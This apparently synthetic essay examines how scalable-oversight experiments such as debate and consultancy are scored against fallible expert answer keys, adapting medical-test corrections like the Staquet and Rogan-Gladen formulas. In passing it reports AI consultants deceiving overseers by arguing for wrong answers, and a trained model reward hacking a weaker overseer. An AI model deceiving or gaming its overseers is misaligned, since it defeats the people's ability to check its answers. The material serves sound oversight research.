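# Scoring AI oversight protocols against an imperfect answer key: do the corrections used for medical tests carry over?

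## How oversight experiments are scored, and the parallel with medical tests

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. This works only when the raters can tell right answers from wrong ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters can't, training produces models that sound truthful without necessarily being so. Researchers have therefore proposed protocols, which are procedures that help an overseer judge a stronger system's answer. The overseer, called the "judge" in most papers in the field, may be a person or a weaker model.

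Experimenters test an oversight protocol by comparing the overseer's verdicts with an answer key, a set of labels they treat as true. Experts usually supply the labels, and they make mistakes. An overseer therefore loses a point for being right where the key is wrong and gains one for sharing the key's mistake. Medical researchers have long had the same problem, because they often have to measure a new test for a disease against an older, fallible one. Statisticians have developed many remedies. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 209 articles on the subject. Whether any of these remedies work for AI oversight depends on how closely an oversight experiment resembles a study of a medical test.

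### Sandwiching

In 2022 no AI system outperformed people at everything, so nobody could test directly how well people would oversee one. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) took up a 2021 proposal, called sandwiching, for getting around this problem. The experimenter picks a task on which the model is more capable than an ordinary person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without help from experts or anything experts have written. Experts judge how well they did only at the end. Bowman and colleagues give the example of people without medical training who try to get sound medical advice from a language model that has absorbed a great deal of both research and nonsense. These people are in the position everyone would be in with a system more capable than any expert,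 except that experts can still catch their mistakes.

Their own experiment was the first test of the design. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from one of two datasets: MMLU, which has exam questions on specialised subjects, or QuALITY, which has questions about stories of some 5,000 words. On QuALITY they had five minutes per question, too little to read the story. They answered 100 questions with the help of a chat assistant and another 100 without it. Alone, they averaged 57% on MMLU and 49% on QuALITY. The assistant alone, with the best prompting method, scored 66% and 67%. People and assistant together scored 75% and 77%, compared with published estimates of 90% and 93.5% for experts. The participants' averages exclude one of the five people on each task, whose unaided score (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY) was so high that they hardly counted as a non-expert.

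However, no experts took part, so the sandwich had no top layer. Bowman and colleagues instead scored the answers against the labels that came with the datasets. They chose this simplification deliberately and acknowledge that it reduces precision. The 90% for experts on MMLU is also only what the dataset's makers assumed a committee of experts would achieve. The 75% therefore measures how often answers agreed with a set of labels, and the experiment did not measure how often those labels are wrong.

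### Debate and consultancy

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the overseer chooses between them. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing the other's errors. In one example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The overseer need not have thought of passports. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

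In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer while the overseer questions it. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate and made the consultant argue for the wrong answer exactly half the time. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, in which a person also faces a single source that may be unreliable.

Experiments have mostly favoured debate. Michael and colleagues had skilled human debaters argue over QuALITY stories that the overseers could not read, and the overseers were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models, and human overseers were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Carro, Mester and colleagues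 (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known scientific and technical developments before and after a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas it changed little with consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The results are less clear when the overseers are weaker language models. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat consultancy on every task, but when the debaters had no information that the overseer lacked, debate did little or no better than letting the overseer answer alone.

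Errors in the key could noticeably affect such figures. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked their debaters whether the answer marked correct really was. The debaters called 10% of the questions arguable and thought the marked answer was more likely wrong than right in another 3%. From this, Michael and colleagues estimate that even an ideal overseer would score only about 92.5%, though they add that the true ceiling may be higher because people can sometimes guess the intended answer to a faulty question. The estimated shortfall of 7.5 points is three-quarters the size of the ten-point gap between debate and consultancy.

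### The parallel, item by item

In a study of a medical test, researchers give the same patients two procedures. The index test is the new test whose accuracy they want to measure. The reference standard is the best available procedure for telling who has the disease. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reserve "gold standard" for a reference that never errs, and "reference standard bias" for the distortion caused by errors in the reference. Each of these has a counterpart in an oversight experiment.

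| Study of a medical test | Oversight experiment |
|---|---|
| Patient | Question, together with the AI's answer to it |
| Disease present or absent | AI's answer correct or wrong |
| Index test, positive or negative | Overseer's verdict, accept or reject |
| Reference standard | Answer key, usually from experts |
| Gold standard | A key without a single wrong label |

Pairing a correct answer with a disease is an arbitrary choice, because the opposite pairing would only swap the names of the two error rates.

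Statisticians have used one model for both kinds of data for decades. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, treats human annotators as diagnostic tests and traces the model to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene on what doctors report about patients' histories. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the medical vocabulary to language models that grade other models' answers. In one of its worked examples, the grader passes 30% of the wrong answers and fails 10% of the correct ones.

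The vocabulary is easy to make exact. Let T = 1 when the AI's answer is in fact correct and T = 0 when it is wrong; let V = 1 when the overseer accepts the answer and V = 0 when the overseer rejects it. Then:

- Sensitivity is the probability of accepting a correct answer: Se = P(V = 1 | T = 1).
- Specificity is the probability of rejecting a wrong answer: Sp = P(V = 0 | T = 0).
- Prevalence is the share of questions on which the AI's answer is correct: π = P(T = 1).

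The plain accuracy that most oversight papers report mixes all three:

accuracy = π × Se + (1 − π) × Sp

In the consultancy experiments of Michael and colleagues, overall accuracy hid a difference between sensitivity and specificity. Human consultants who argued for a wrong answer deceived the overseer 40% of the time, so specificity was 60%. Overall accuracy was 74%, so sensitivity must have been near 88% if consultants argued for right and wrong answers equally often. When GPT-4 was the consultant, overall accuracy was similar, at 80%, but the pattern reversed. Overseers were right 74% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the correct answer and 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied so badly that overseers could tell.

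Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoid plain accuracy for a related reason. One model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second model may criticise it, and a weaker model accepts or rejects it. The share of correct solutions varies between settings, and accuracy would overrate an overseer that always gives the same verdict. In the three pairings of models where criticism helped, it raised what medicine calls specificity, cutting the acceptance of wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. Sensitivity stayed about the same, because the weaker model rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

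In a debate between two assigned sides, the overseer picks one of two answers, so there is no single AI answer to accept or reject. We can instead choose one debater's answer, such as the first debater's, and count a vote for it as acceptance. Bowman and colleagues used questions with four options, which fit this scheme only if we score each option separately by whether the participant accepted it.

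Conditional independence concerns two raters at once. Let K be the expert's label for the same answer. Overseer and expert are conditionally independent if, once the truth is fixed, one rater's error tells nothing about the other's:

P(V, K | T) = P(V | T) × P(K | T)

Two good raters who meet this condition will still agree often, because both track the truth, but the truth must account for all of their agreement. The Dawid and Skene model assumes this when it multiplies the raters' probabilities together within each true category. The simplest latent class models, which treat the truth as unobserved and infer error rates from patterns of agreement, do the same.

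Suppose an AI answers half of 1,000 questions correctly, so prevalence is 50%. The overseer is right 80% of the time and the expert whose labels form the key is right 90%, and each is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers. The overseer then errs on 200 questions and the expert on 100. If the two are conditionally independent, they err together on about 20 questions (20% of 10% of 1,000). If instead the overseer errs on every question the expert gets wrong, they err together on 100. The key marks the overseer's mistaken verdict as right on each of these shared errors. The score therefore differs between the two cases even though the overseer is equally good in both, and the expert's labels aren't enough to tell which case holds.

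### Three assumptions

The medical methods rely on different combinations of three assumptions: several independent raters examine each case, their error rates stay stable, and no adversary is trying to fool them. All three are harder to satisfy in oversight experiments.

Independent raters are scarce. For each QuALITY question that Michael and colleagues used, three or five people had read the whole story and checked the answer, which is more than is usual in the field. Harder material gets less checking. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) notes that current protocols assume a single human can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, whereas experts will still disagree about some subtasks of hard research questions.

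Oversight experiments also keep raters apart less carefully than medical studies try to. Under STARD, the reporting guideline for studies of test accuracy, researchers report whether the people who read the test were masked, meaning kept unaware of information that might sway them; *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* lists this among the items specific to such research. An overseer in a debate cannot be masked in this way, because the procedure consists of reading the debaters' arguments. If the expert reads the same arguments before labelling the question, one persuasive falsehood can mislead both the expert and the overseer. Overseers can also learn from the answer key itself. Michael and colleagues showed overseers the marked answer after every debate and rewarded them for choosing what the question writer had marked as correct, so, as they note, the debates became partly about what the writer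 had in mind. An overseer who gets good at judging what the writer had in mind will reproduce some of the key's errors, which breaks conditional independence in a way that inflates the overseer's measured accuracy.

Prevalence is relevant to the assumption that error rates are stable. In a clinic, it depends on which patients come in. In consultancy experiments, the researcher usually sets it at 50% by assigning the consultant each side equally often. Khan and colleagues ran every consultancy twice, once for each answer, so as long as exactly one option is right, half of the consultant's answers are truly correct even where the key has the options reversed. But AI systems in ordinary use are not wrong half the time. When Kenton and colleagues looked only at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would itself have chosen, that answer was correct on 88% of reading questions, 84%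 of questions without a source text and 71% of questions with images. An overseer who accepted every answer would have scored 88% on the reading questions with a specificity of zero.

In Kenton and colleagues' data, the error rates changed along with the prevalence, so one cannot find the new accuracy by putting the new π into the formula and keeping the old error rates. Overseers rejected wrong answers less often when the consultant had chosen them than when the experimenters had assigned them. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions a strong model gets wrong are also harder than average for the overseer. If so, specificity measured on assigned wrong answers would overestimate specificity on wrong answers the model chooses itself.

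In most of medicine, nothing is trying to mislead the test. In oversight experiments, a debater or consultant does better by persuading the overseer. Khan and colleagues found that selecting consultants' arguments for persuasiveness made language-model overseers less accurate, while the same kind of selection in debate made them more accurate. The overseer's error rate therefore depends partly on the opponent. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model this by treating oversight as a game and giving both players Elo ratings, as in chess. In their model, the overseer's chance of success depends only on the difference between the two ratings, and an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent should win about one game in eleven.

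Training can widen such a gap during an experiment. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it according to the votes of a weaker model, the overseer. Without a critic, the overseer's verdicts became less accurate as training went on. With a critic trained to attack the solutions, they stayed accurate for much longer. The overseer was never updated, but an error rate measured at the start of the run without a critic would still have been out of date by the end.

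## Correcting a score when the expert's error rates are known

If researchers know how often the expert behind the answer key errs, and the expert and the overseer err independently, they can calculate the overseer's true sensitivity and specificity with simple algebra. Staquet, Rozencweig and colleagues (1981) proposed the best-known form of this correction for medical tests whose reference standard is fallible.

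### Deriving the formula

Write Se_K and Sp_K for the expert's sensitivity and specificity, and keep Se and Sp for the overseer's. Either rater can accept an answer in two ways, by recognising a correct one or by passing a wrong one:

P(K = 1) = π × Se_K + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp_K)

P(V = 1) = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

The probability that both accept the same answer is

P(V = 1, K = 1) = π × Se × Se_K + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp) × (1 − Sp_K)

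Only this last equation needs conditional independence, which lets us multiply the two raters' probabilities. If the raters share errors, the equation does not hold, and neither does anything derived from it.

Now multiply the equation for P(V = 1) by (1 − Sp_K) and subtract the result from the last equation. The terms for wrong answers cancel and leave π × Se × (Se_K + Sp_K − 1). Subtracting (1 − Sp_K) from P(K = 1) leaves π × (Se_K + Sp_K − 1). The factor in brackets is the expert's Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Dividing the first remainder by the second gives the overseer's sensitivity:

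Se = [P(V = 1, K = 1) − (1 − Sp_K) × P(V = 1)] / [P(K = 1) − (1 − Sp_K)]

The same steps applied to rejections give the specificity:

Sp = [P(V = 0, K = 0) − (1 − Se_K) × P(V = 0)] / [P(K = 0) − (1 − Se_K)]

Take the earlier example of 1,000 questions, half of which the AI answers correctly. The overseer is right 80% of the time, the expert 90%, and their errors are independent. Researchers would see these counts:

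| | Expert marks correct | Expert marks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer accepts | 370 | 130 |
| Overseer rejects | 130 | 370 |

The overseer agrees with the key on 740 questions, so the raw score is 74%. The formula gives a sensitivity of (0.37 − 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.32 / 0.4 = 80%, and the specificity is also 80%.

When the expert is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, with accuracy r, a shortcut gives the overseer's overall accuracy at any prevalence:

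accuracy = (agreement + r − 1) / (2r − 1)

Errors of this kind in the key therefore shrink the difference between two protocols by the factor 2r − 1 but can't reverse it. If we read Michael and colleagues' estimated ceiling of 92.5% as the key's accuracy, their 84% for debate becomes 90% and their 74% for consultancy becomes 78%, so the gap grows from 10 points to nearly 12. This is only an illustration, since the overseers in that study may well have learned some of the key's errors.

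### Brenner's equations

Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, tested the Staquet formula against a second correction, which they attribute to a 1996 paper by Brenner. Where the Staquet formula subtracts the contribution of the reference standard's errors, this one takes a weighted average. If Se_m and Sp_m are the values measured against the key, the "corrected" sensitivity is

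[P(K = 1) × Se_K × Se_m + P(K = 0) × (1 − Sp_K) × (1 − Sp_m)] / [P(K = 1) × Se_K + P(K = 0) × (1 − Sp_K)]

A simulation compared the Staquet and Brenner corrections on studies of 50 to 1,000 patients, with 200 runs at each size, a prevalence of 30% and independent errors. The reference standard was better than the index test in one setting, worse in another and equally good in a third. The Staquet formula came close to the true values in all three, although it slightly overestimated sensitivity in small samples when the index test was better. Uncorrected sensitivities were more than 10 points too low, and the Brenner correction did worse than no correction.

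Sherwin (2022) offers an explanation in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*. Brenner's equations calculate a test's apparent accuracy from its true accuracy, and Sherwin believes that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues may have misread them as doing the reverse. The algebra supports this, because Sherwin's own equation for apparent sensitivity has the same form as the supposed correction. In the running example, it turns the true 80% into the observed 74%, and applying it again to the 74% gives 69%. The simulation therefore seems to have applied the distortion twice, so we can learn little from it about Brenner's work. It is still good evidence for the Staquet formula, which Sherwin rederived and found equivalent to one that Gart and Buck published in 1966.

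The choice of formula matters in practice. In one of the clinical datasets Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reanalysed, a cell test for precancerous changes had a measured sensitivity of 65% against biopsy. The Staquet formula raised this to 89%, and the misdirected one lowered it to 50%.

### Estimating how often the AI is right

A similar formula answers a different question. Suppose an overseer has judged a new batch of AI answers for which there is no key, and we want to know what share of them is correct. The share that the overseer accepts is a poor guide, as Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed for screening tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. If p is that share, solving the equation for P(V = 1) gives

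π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For example, if an AI is right 70% of the time, an overseer with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity accepts 62% of its answers, and the formula converts that 62% back to 70%. This formula takes the overseer's error rates as inputs, whereas the Staquet formula calculates them. The two are easy to confuse because the shortcut above has the same form as this formula, but the shortcut corrects the share of verdicts that match the key, using the expert's error rates.

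In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply the Rogan-Gladen formula to language models that grade other models' answers. Their example grader passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, so it overrates any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates any model above that. To correct for this, they have people label a separate calibration set, estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity on it, and build a confidence interval that accounts for sampling error in both the test and calibration sets. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers, their 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true accuracy.

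On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, the method's intervals for six models' win rates were again reliable, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven graders examined there was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than one made directly from the same number of human labels. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, one grader was accurate enough.

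Lee and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth, an assumption that is in doubt in oversight experiments. One of their method's main advantages also depends on this assumption. Unlike several rival estimators, the Rogan-Gladen estimate stays unbiased when the calibration and test sets contain different shares of correct answers, provided the grader's error rates are the same in both.

Fallible labels undo this advantage. Suppose researchers calibrate the 80% overseer against the 90% expert on questions that the AI answers correctly half the time. They will measure a sensitivity and specificity of 74%. If they use these values to score the AI that is right 70% of the time, the formula returns 75%, although the expert would have marked only 66% of its answers correct. To recover the true 70%, they would first have to correct the overseer's error rates with the Staquet formula.

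### Dividing by a small J

The Staquet formula divides by the expert's Youden's J, and the Rogan-Gladen formula divides by the overseer's. A rater with J = 0 accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, so the truth cannot be recovered from the rater's verdicts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore explicitly requires a non-zero J for its result on the Rogan-Gladen estimate.

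The corrected score becomes imprecise well before J reaches zero, because dividing by J multiplies the sampling error by 1/J and the variance by 1/J². With 1,000 questions, the observed 74% agreement has a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 points, which the correction widens to 3.4. If the expert were right only 60% of the time, J would be 0.2 and the margin on the corrected score would be about 15 points.

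Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example in which the correction made the estimate worse. Mistral Large, a language model, graded two smaller models on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction, with one set of error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points behind. With shared error rates, the correction divides the raw gap by a single J, here about 0.38. The grader's J was close to that on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the correction magnified a gap that the grader's errors had created. Separate error rates for each model gave an interval that included the true gap but ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

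An alternative, PPI++, starts from the share of correct answers in the human-labelled sample and relies less on the grader as J falls. It at least put Gemma ahead, though by 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J with a confidence interval and drawing a weaker conclusion when J is low, because changing the estimator may not help enough.

The Staquet formula also has a weakness when nearly all or nearly none of the AI's answers are correct. Its denominators are π × J for sensitivity and (1 − π) × J for specificity, and either can be tiny even with a good expert. Suppose an AI gets 880 of 1,000 questions right. An expert with 90% accuracy will mark 196 answers as wrong, but 88 of those are correct. The formula estimates from this mixture how the overseer treats the 120 answers that are truly wrong. The sensitivity denominator is 0.096, and if there were only 100 questions, chance could easily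 put its estimate anywhere between 0.02 and 0.17.

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that the formula could return values below 0 or above 1 when prevalence was under 10% or over 90%. At a prevalence of 1%, the average estimated sensitivity was in the trillions. This is awkward for oversight research, because researchers want to know the specificity of an overseer who supervises a mostly reliable AI.

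### Where the expert's error rates could come from

So far the expert's 90% has been a given. In a real study someone has to supply it, and the answer depends heavily on the figure chosen. If the overseer agrees with the key on 74% of questions, the shortcut gives:

| Assumed accuracy of the expert | Corrected accuracy of the overseer |
|---|---|
| 100% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 90% | 80% |
| 85% | 84% |
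| 80% | 90% |
| 74% | 100% |

Assuming higher error rates for the experts raises the overseer's corrected score, so a team that favours a particular protocol has a reason to overestimate those rates. It would be safer to set the rates before anyone sees the scores.

Medical researchers often borrow the rates from earlier studies. This works only if the reference standard performs equally well in the new study, and sometimes it clearly doesn't. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reanalysed a study of children's teeth in which the reference standard was visual inspection. Earlier work had put the sensitivity of inspection at 79.6% and its specificity at 79.9%, but in this study it found early decay in more than 90% of the teeth. With those error rates, it would have flagged only 79.6% even if every tooth had been decayed, so the formula estimated the prevalence at 120%.

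Error rates borrowed from another study can also be too imprecise to help. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) corrects the results of a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant people, or 5.3%. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the test's specificity, which an earlier study estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

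Oversight researchers will seldom know their experts' error rates, because a panel recruited for one set of questions has no track record on them. Medicine has the same difficulty when its reference standard is a person. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* notes that expert microscopists serve as the standard for malaria tests, although an individual microscopist's accuracy is usually unknown.

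Researchers could instead ask the same expert to label some questions twice, or ask several experts to label the same questions. Repeat labelling catches slips and guesses, but an expert with a misconception will usually repeat the same wrong answer. Agreement between experts looks more promising. If two experts each judge correct and wrong answers with the same accuracy r, and err independently, they agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². If they agree 82% of the time and both do better than chance, each is right 90% of the time. Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, use this kind of reasoning to turn kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, into error rates for the doctors who interpret a test.

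The inference from agreement to accuracy depends on its assumptions. One expert who is always right and another who is right 82% of the time would also agree on 82% of questions. Shared mistakes distort the inference more. Omurtag and Fenton describe a disease with two forms, one that every reader recognises and one that every reader misses. If healthy patients also divide into those every reader classifies correctly and those every reader misclassifies, the readers agree perfectly, but their accuracy can take any value. Likewise, if every expert falls for a trap in 100 of 1,000 questions and answers the rest correctly, they will always agree but be right only 90% of the time. Their agreement would suggest a perfect key, so researchers would leave the overseer's score uncorrected.

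In their own application, Omurtag and Fenton compared two readings of brain-wave recordings from emergency patients, one by a specialist who had the patient's medical information and one by specialists who didn't. They used agreement to estimate how reliably specialists read a recording, but they still had to assume how accurate the fully informed procedure was. When they lowered its assumed sensitivity from 100% to 90% and its specificity from 100% to 98%, the estimated specificity of the uninformed procedure rose from 64% to 81%.

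When the rates are this uncertain, it is more honest to report a range than a single corrected score. Edwards and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible error rates and discarding those inconsistent with the data, such as any expert accuracy below 74% in the table above. In their 2019 review, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe a method by Emerson and colleagues that gives upper and lower bounds on a test's sensitivity and specificity. To narrow the range, researchers would need to verify the labels for at least some of the questions, using a procedure more trustworthy than the experts.

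## Answer keys built from several imperfect sources

Researchers can combine several sources into a key with fewer errors instead of correcting a score for one expert's errors. In medical research, a key that combines sources by a fixed rule is called a composite reference standard. Unlike a latent class model, a fixed rule doesn't require estimates of the sources' error rates. But the key's accuracy still depends on those rates and on whether the sources make the same mistakes.

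### Any, all or most

Suppose two experts judge every AI answer, each with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and they err independently. Under an "any" rule, the key marks an answer correct if at least one expert accepts it. Both experts reject a correct answer 1% of the time and a wrong answer 81% of the time, so this rule has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 81%. Under an "all" rule, both experts must accept the answer, which gives a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 99%. With three such experts, researchers can follow the majority, which is right 97.2% of the time (all three experts are right 72.9% of the time, and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time).

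| Key | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 90% | 90% | 0.80 |
| Two experts, "any" | 99% | 81% | 0.80 |
| Two experts, "all" | 81% | 99% | 0.80 |
| Three experts, majority | 97.2% | 97.2% | 0.94 |

With two experts, J is no higher than with one, because either rule reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. That can still be useful. In the earlier example, the AI answers 880 of 1,000 questions correctly. A single expert marks 196 of its answers as wrong, 88 of them by mistake, and an overseer with a true specificity of 80% would appear to have 53%. With two experts and the "any" rule, the key marks 106 answers as wrong, only 9 of them by mistake, and the measured specificity is 75%. With a majority vote of three experts, it is about 70%. Two experts can therefore measure specificity better than three when the AI is mostly right.

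All of this assumes independent errors, but experts who learned from the same textbooks may make the same mistakes. If all three experts share half their errors, they are all wrong on the same 5% of the questions. On the other 95%, each expert independently errs about 5.3% of the time, and the majority errs about 0.8% of the time. Overall, the majority is right 94.2% of the time, instead of 97.2%. Adding two experts with the same shared errors would raise this only to 94.9%, and adding more could never raise it above 95%. Extra experts outvote individual mistakes, so the errors left in the key are mostly ones that every expert makes, and an overseer may well make them too.

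### A composite for typhoid

Blood culture, the usual reference standard for typhoid, almost never gives a false positive but misses about half of all cases, so adding a second test under an "any" rule can find many of the missing ones. However, Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, found 21 studies that said they used a composite reference standard, and no two used the same one.

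Storey and colleagues also constructed an example to show how a composite affects a new test's score. In it, 20% of patients have typhoid. The composite counts patients as having typhoid if they have a fever and test positive on either blood culture or a hypothetical second test, which has a sensitivity and specificity of 85%. The composite itself has a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 88%. The new test's true values are 80% and 90%, but its apparent values depend on how strongly its results correlate with the second test's once the truth is fixed:

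| Correlation with the second test | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 85.2% |
| 0.4 | 65.6% | 89.4% |
| 0.7 | 75.4% | 92.6% |

The new test is equally good in every row. It looks better further down the table because it shares more errors with part of the composite. At a correlation of 0.7, apparent sensitivity and specificity are both within five points of their true values, though apparent specificity is already too high. They are this close only because the credit for shared errors happens to offset most of the penalty for the composite's other errors.

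An overseer who thinks like one member of a group of experts would gain in the same way. In *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose that studies of medical tests report correlations between tests that doctors use together. They also propose that studies state when the reference standard is a composite and how they dealt with its limitations. Oversight researchers could at least report how often the overseer agrees with each expert.

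### When the key contains the result it is scoring

The problem is worse if the overseer's own verdict helps to form the key, which medical researchers call incorporation bias. Suppose the key is decided by majority vote among two experts who are each right 90% of the time and an overseer who is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The key is right 95.4% of the time, which is better than either expert alone. The overseer agrees with it on 83% of questions, because it loses a point only when both experts vote against it. An overseer who flipped a coin would score 59% against this key but 50% against either expert alone, so a more accurate key can give a more misleading score.

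A test result can enter the reference standard indirectly, though few researchers would openly give the overseer a vote. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study of scans for faulty shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the doctors' decision to replace the shunt, and doctors often rely on scans to decide this. The review separately describes a related problem, in which someone who knows that the new test was positive may search the reference scan more carefully for signs of disease.

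Experts who settle labels with AI help can introduce the same bias. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had crowdworkers label the themes in 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the key included every label that at least three of them chose. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the key using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong labels and missed ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 when the crowdworkers had worked alone and 0.79 when they had seen its suggestions. The score of another language model, Llama, rose about as much when the crowdworkers had seen Llama's suggestions.

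Expertise may not prevent this. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) found that expert annotators' agreement with a language model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions. These were interpretive tasks without a clear right answer, so some of the increase may reflect better labels. We can't tell by checking whether the annotators agree with each other, because seeing the suggestions raises that agreement too. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, all five crowdworkers endorsed 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked alone, and 38% when the interface highlighted those labels in advance.

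In an oversight experiment, the risk is greatest if the expert consults the same model whose answer the overseer judges, because one false claim can then mislead both. Experts who want AI help should therefore record their own label before they see any suggestion.

### Expert panels

A panel of experts can weigh the evidence case by case instead of following a fixed rule. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 medical studies that used such panels. Three-quarters of the panels of known size had only two or three members. Most panels decided in a joint meeting, where members can correct or mislead one another. Only 36% of the studies explained how the panel handled disagreements.

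Panels also differ in whether they see the result of the test under study. Of the 53 studies that reported what their panels could see, 23 withheld that result and 21 withheld nothing. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023) argue in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* that panels must not see it, because incorporation bias may otherwise make the test look more accurate than it is. Bertens and colleagues agree about the danger but point out that a panel without the result may misdiagnose more patients. As a compromise, the panel can decide once without the result and again with it. Two of the 81 studies did so, but *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn’s disease)*, a large comparison of bowel scans, describes such staged approaches as impractical at its scale.

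Oversight researchers can hide the overseer's verdict from the experts and lose almost no useful information, because an overseer who knows less than the experts has little to teach them about the right answer. The choice is harder in medicine, where a scan contains evidence about the patient that the panel may need. Hiding the debate could lose more than hiding the verdict, because a debater may have found a real error that the experts missed. The two-stage procedure would suit that case.

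Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, used a specialist panel to test AI diagnoses of 184 patients in an emergency intensive care unit. Three senior specialists diagnosed each patient independently, without seeing the four models' diagnoses. Their agreement on the main diagnosis was high (kappa 0.82). When they disagreed, a wider team of specialists settled the diagnosis, and Zheng and colleagues excluded cases that remained in dispute. When the best model had the full record, its first-choice diagnosis matched the panel's for 64.1% of patients.

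This procedure kept the models' answers out of the key, but it could not make the specialists' errors independent of the models' errors. Both worked from the same patient records, so a misleading test result could have led both to the same wrong diagnosis. A panel can also lose information when it has to answer yes or no. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Dichotomization of the reference standard*, warn that forcing a verdict on uncertain cases can bias the estimated accuracy of a test. A panel that labels AI answers could also record its confidence, so that researchers can check whether the result depends on the doubtful questions.

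### Re-examining only the disagreements

Panels are expensive, and one way to save money is to send them only the cases where the test and the reference standard disagree. In medicine, this is called discrepancy analysis, and the additional test that decides the disputed cases is called the resolver. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note that methodologists typically advise against this method because its estimates are biased.

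The running example shows how the bias arises. The 80% overseer and the independent 90% expert agree on 740 of the 1,000 answers and disagree on 260. On 80 of those 260 the overseer is right, and on the other 180 the expert is. Researchers now re-examine the 260 and replace the expert's label with the resolver's:

| Resolver | Overseer's score |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Always right | 82% |
| Right 90% of the time, independently | 83% |
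| Coin flip | 87% |

The score can only go up, because re-examination can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. Even with a perfect resolver, the score ends up above the true 80%, because nobody re-examines the 20 wrong answers on which the overseer and expert agree. In this example, a worse resolver raises the score further by siding with the overseer on questions the overseer got wrong.

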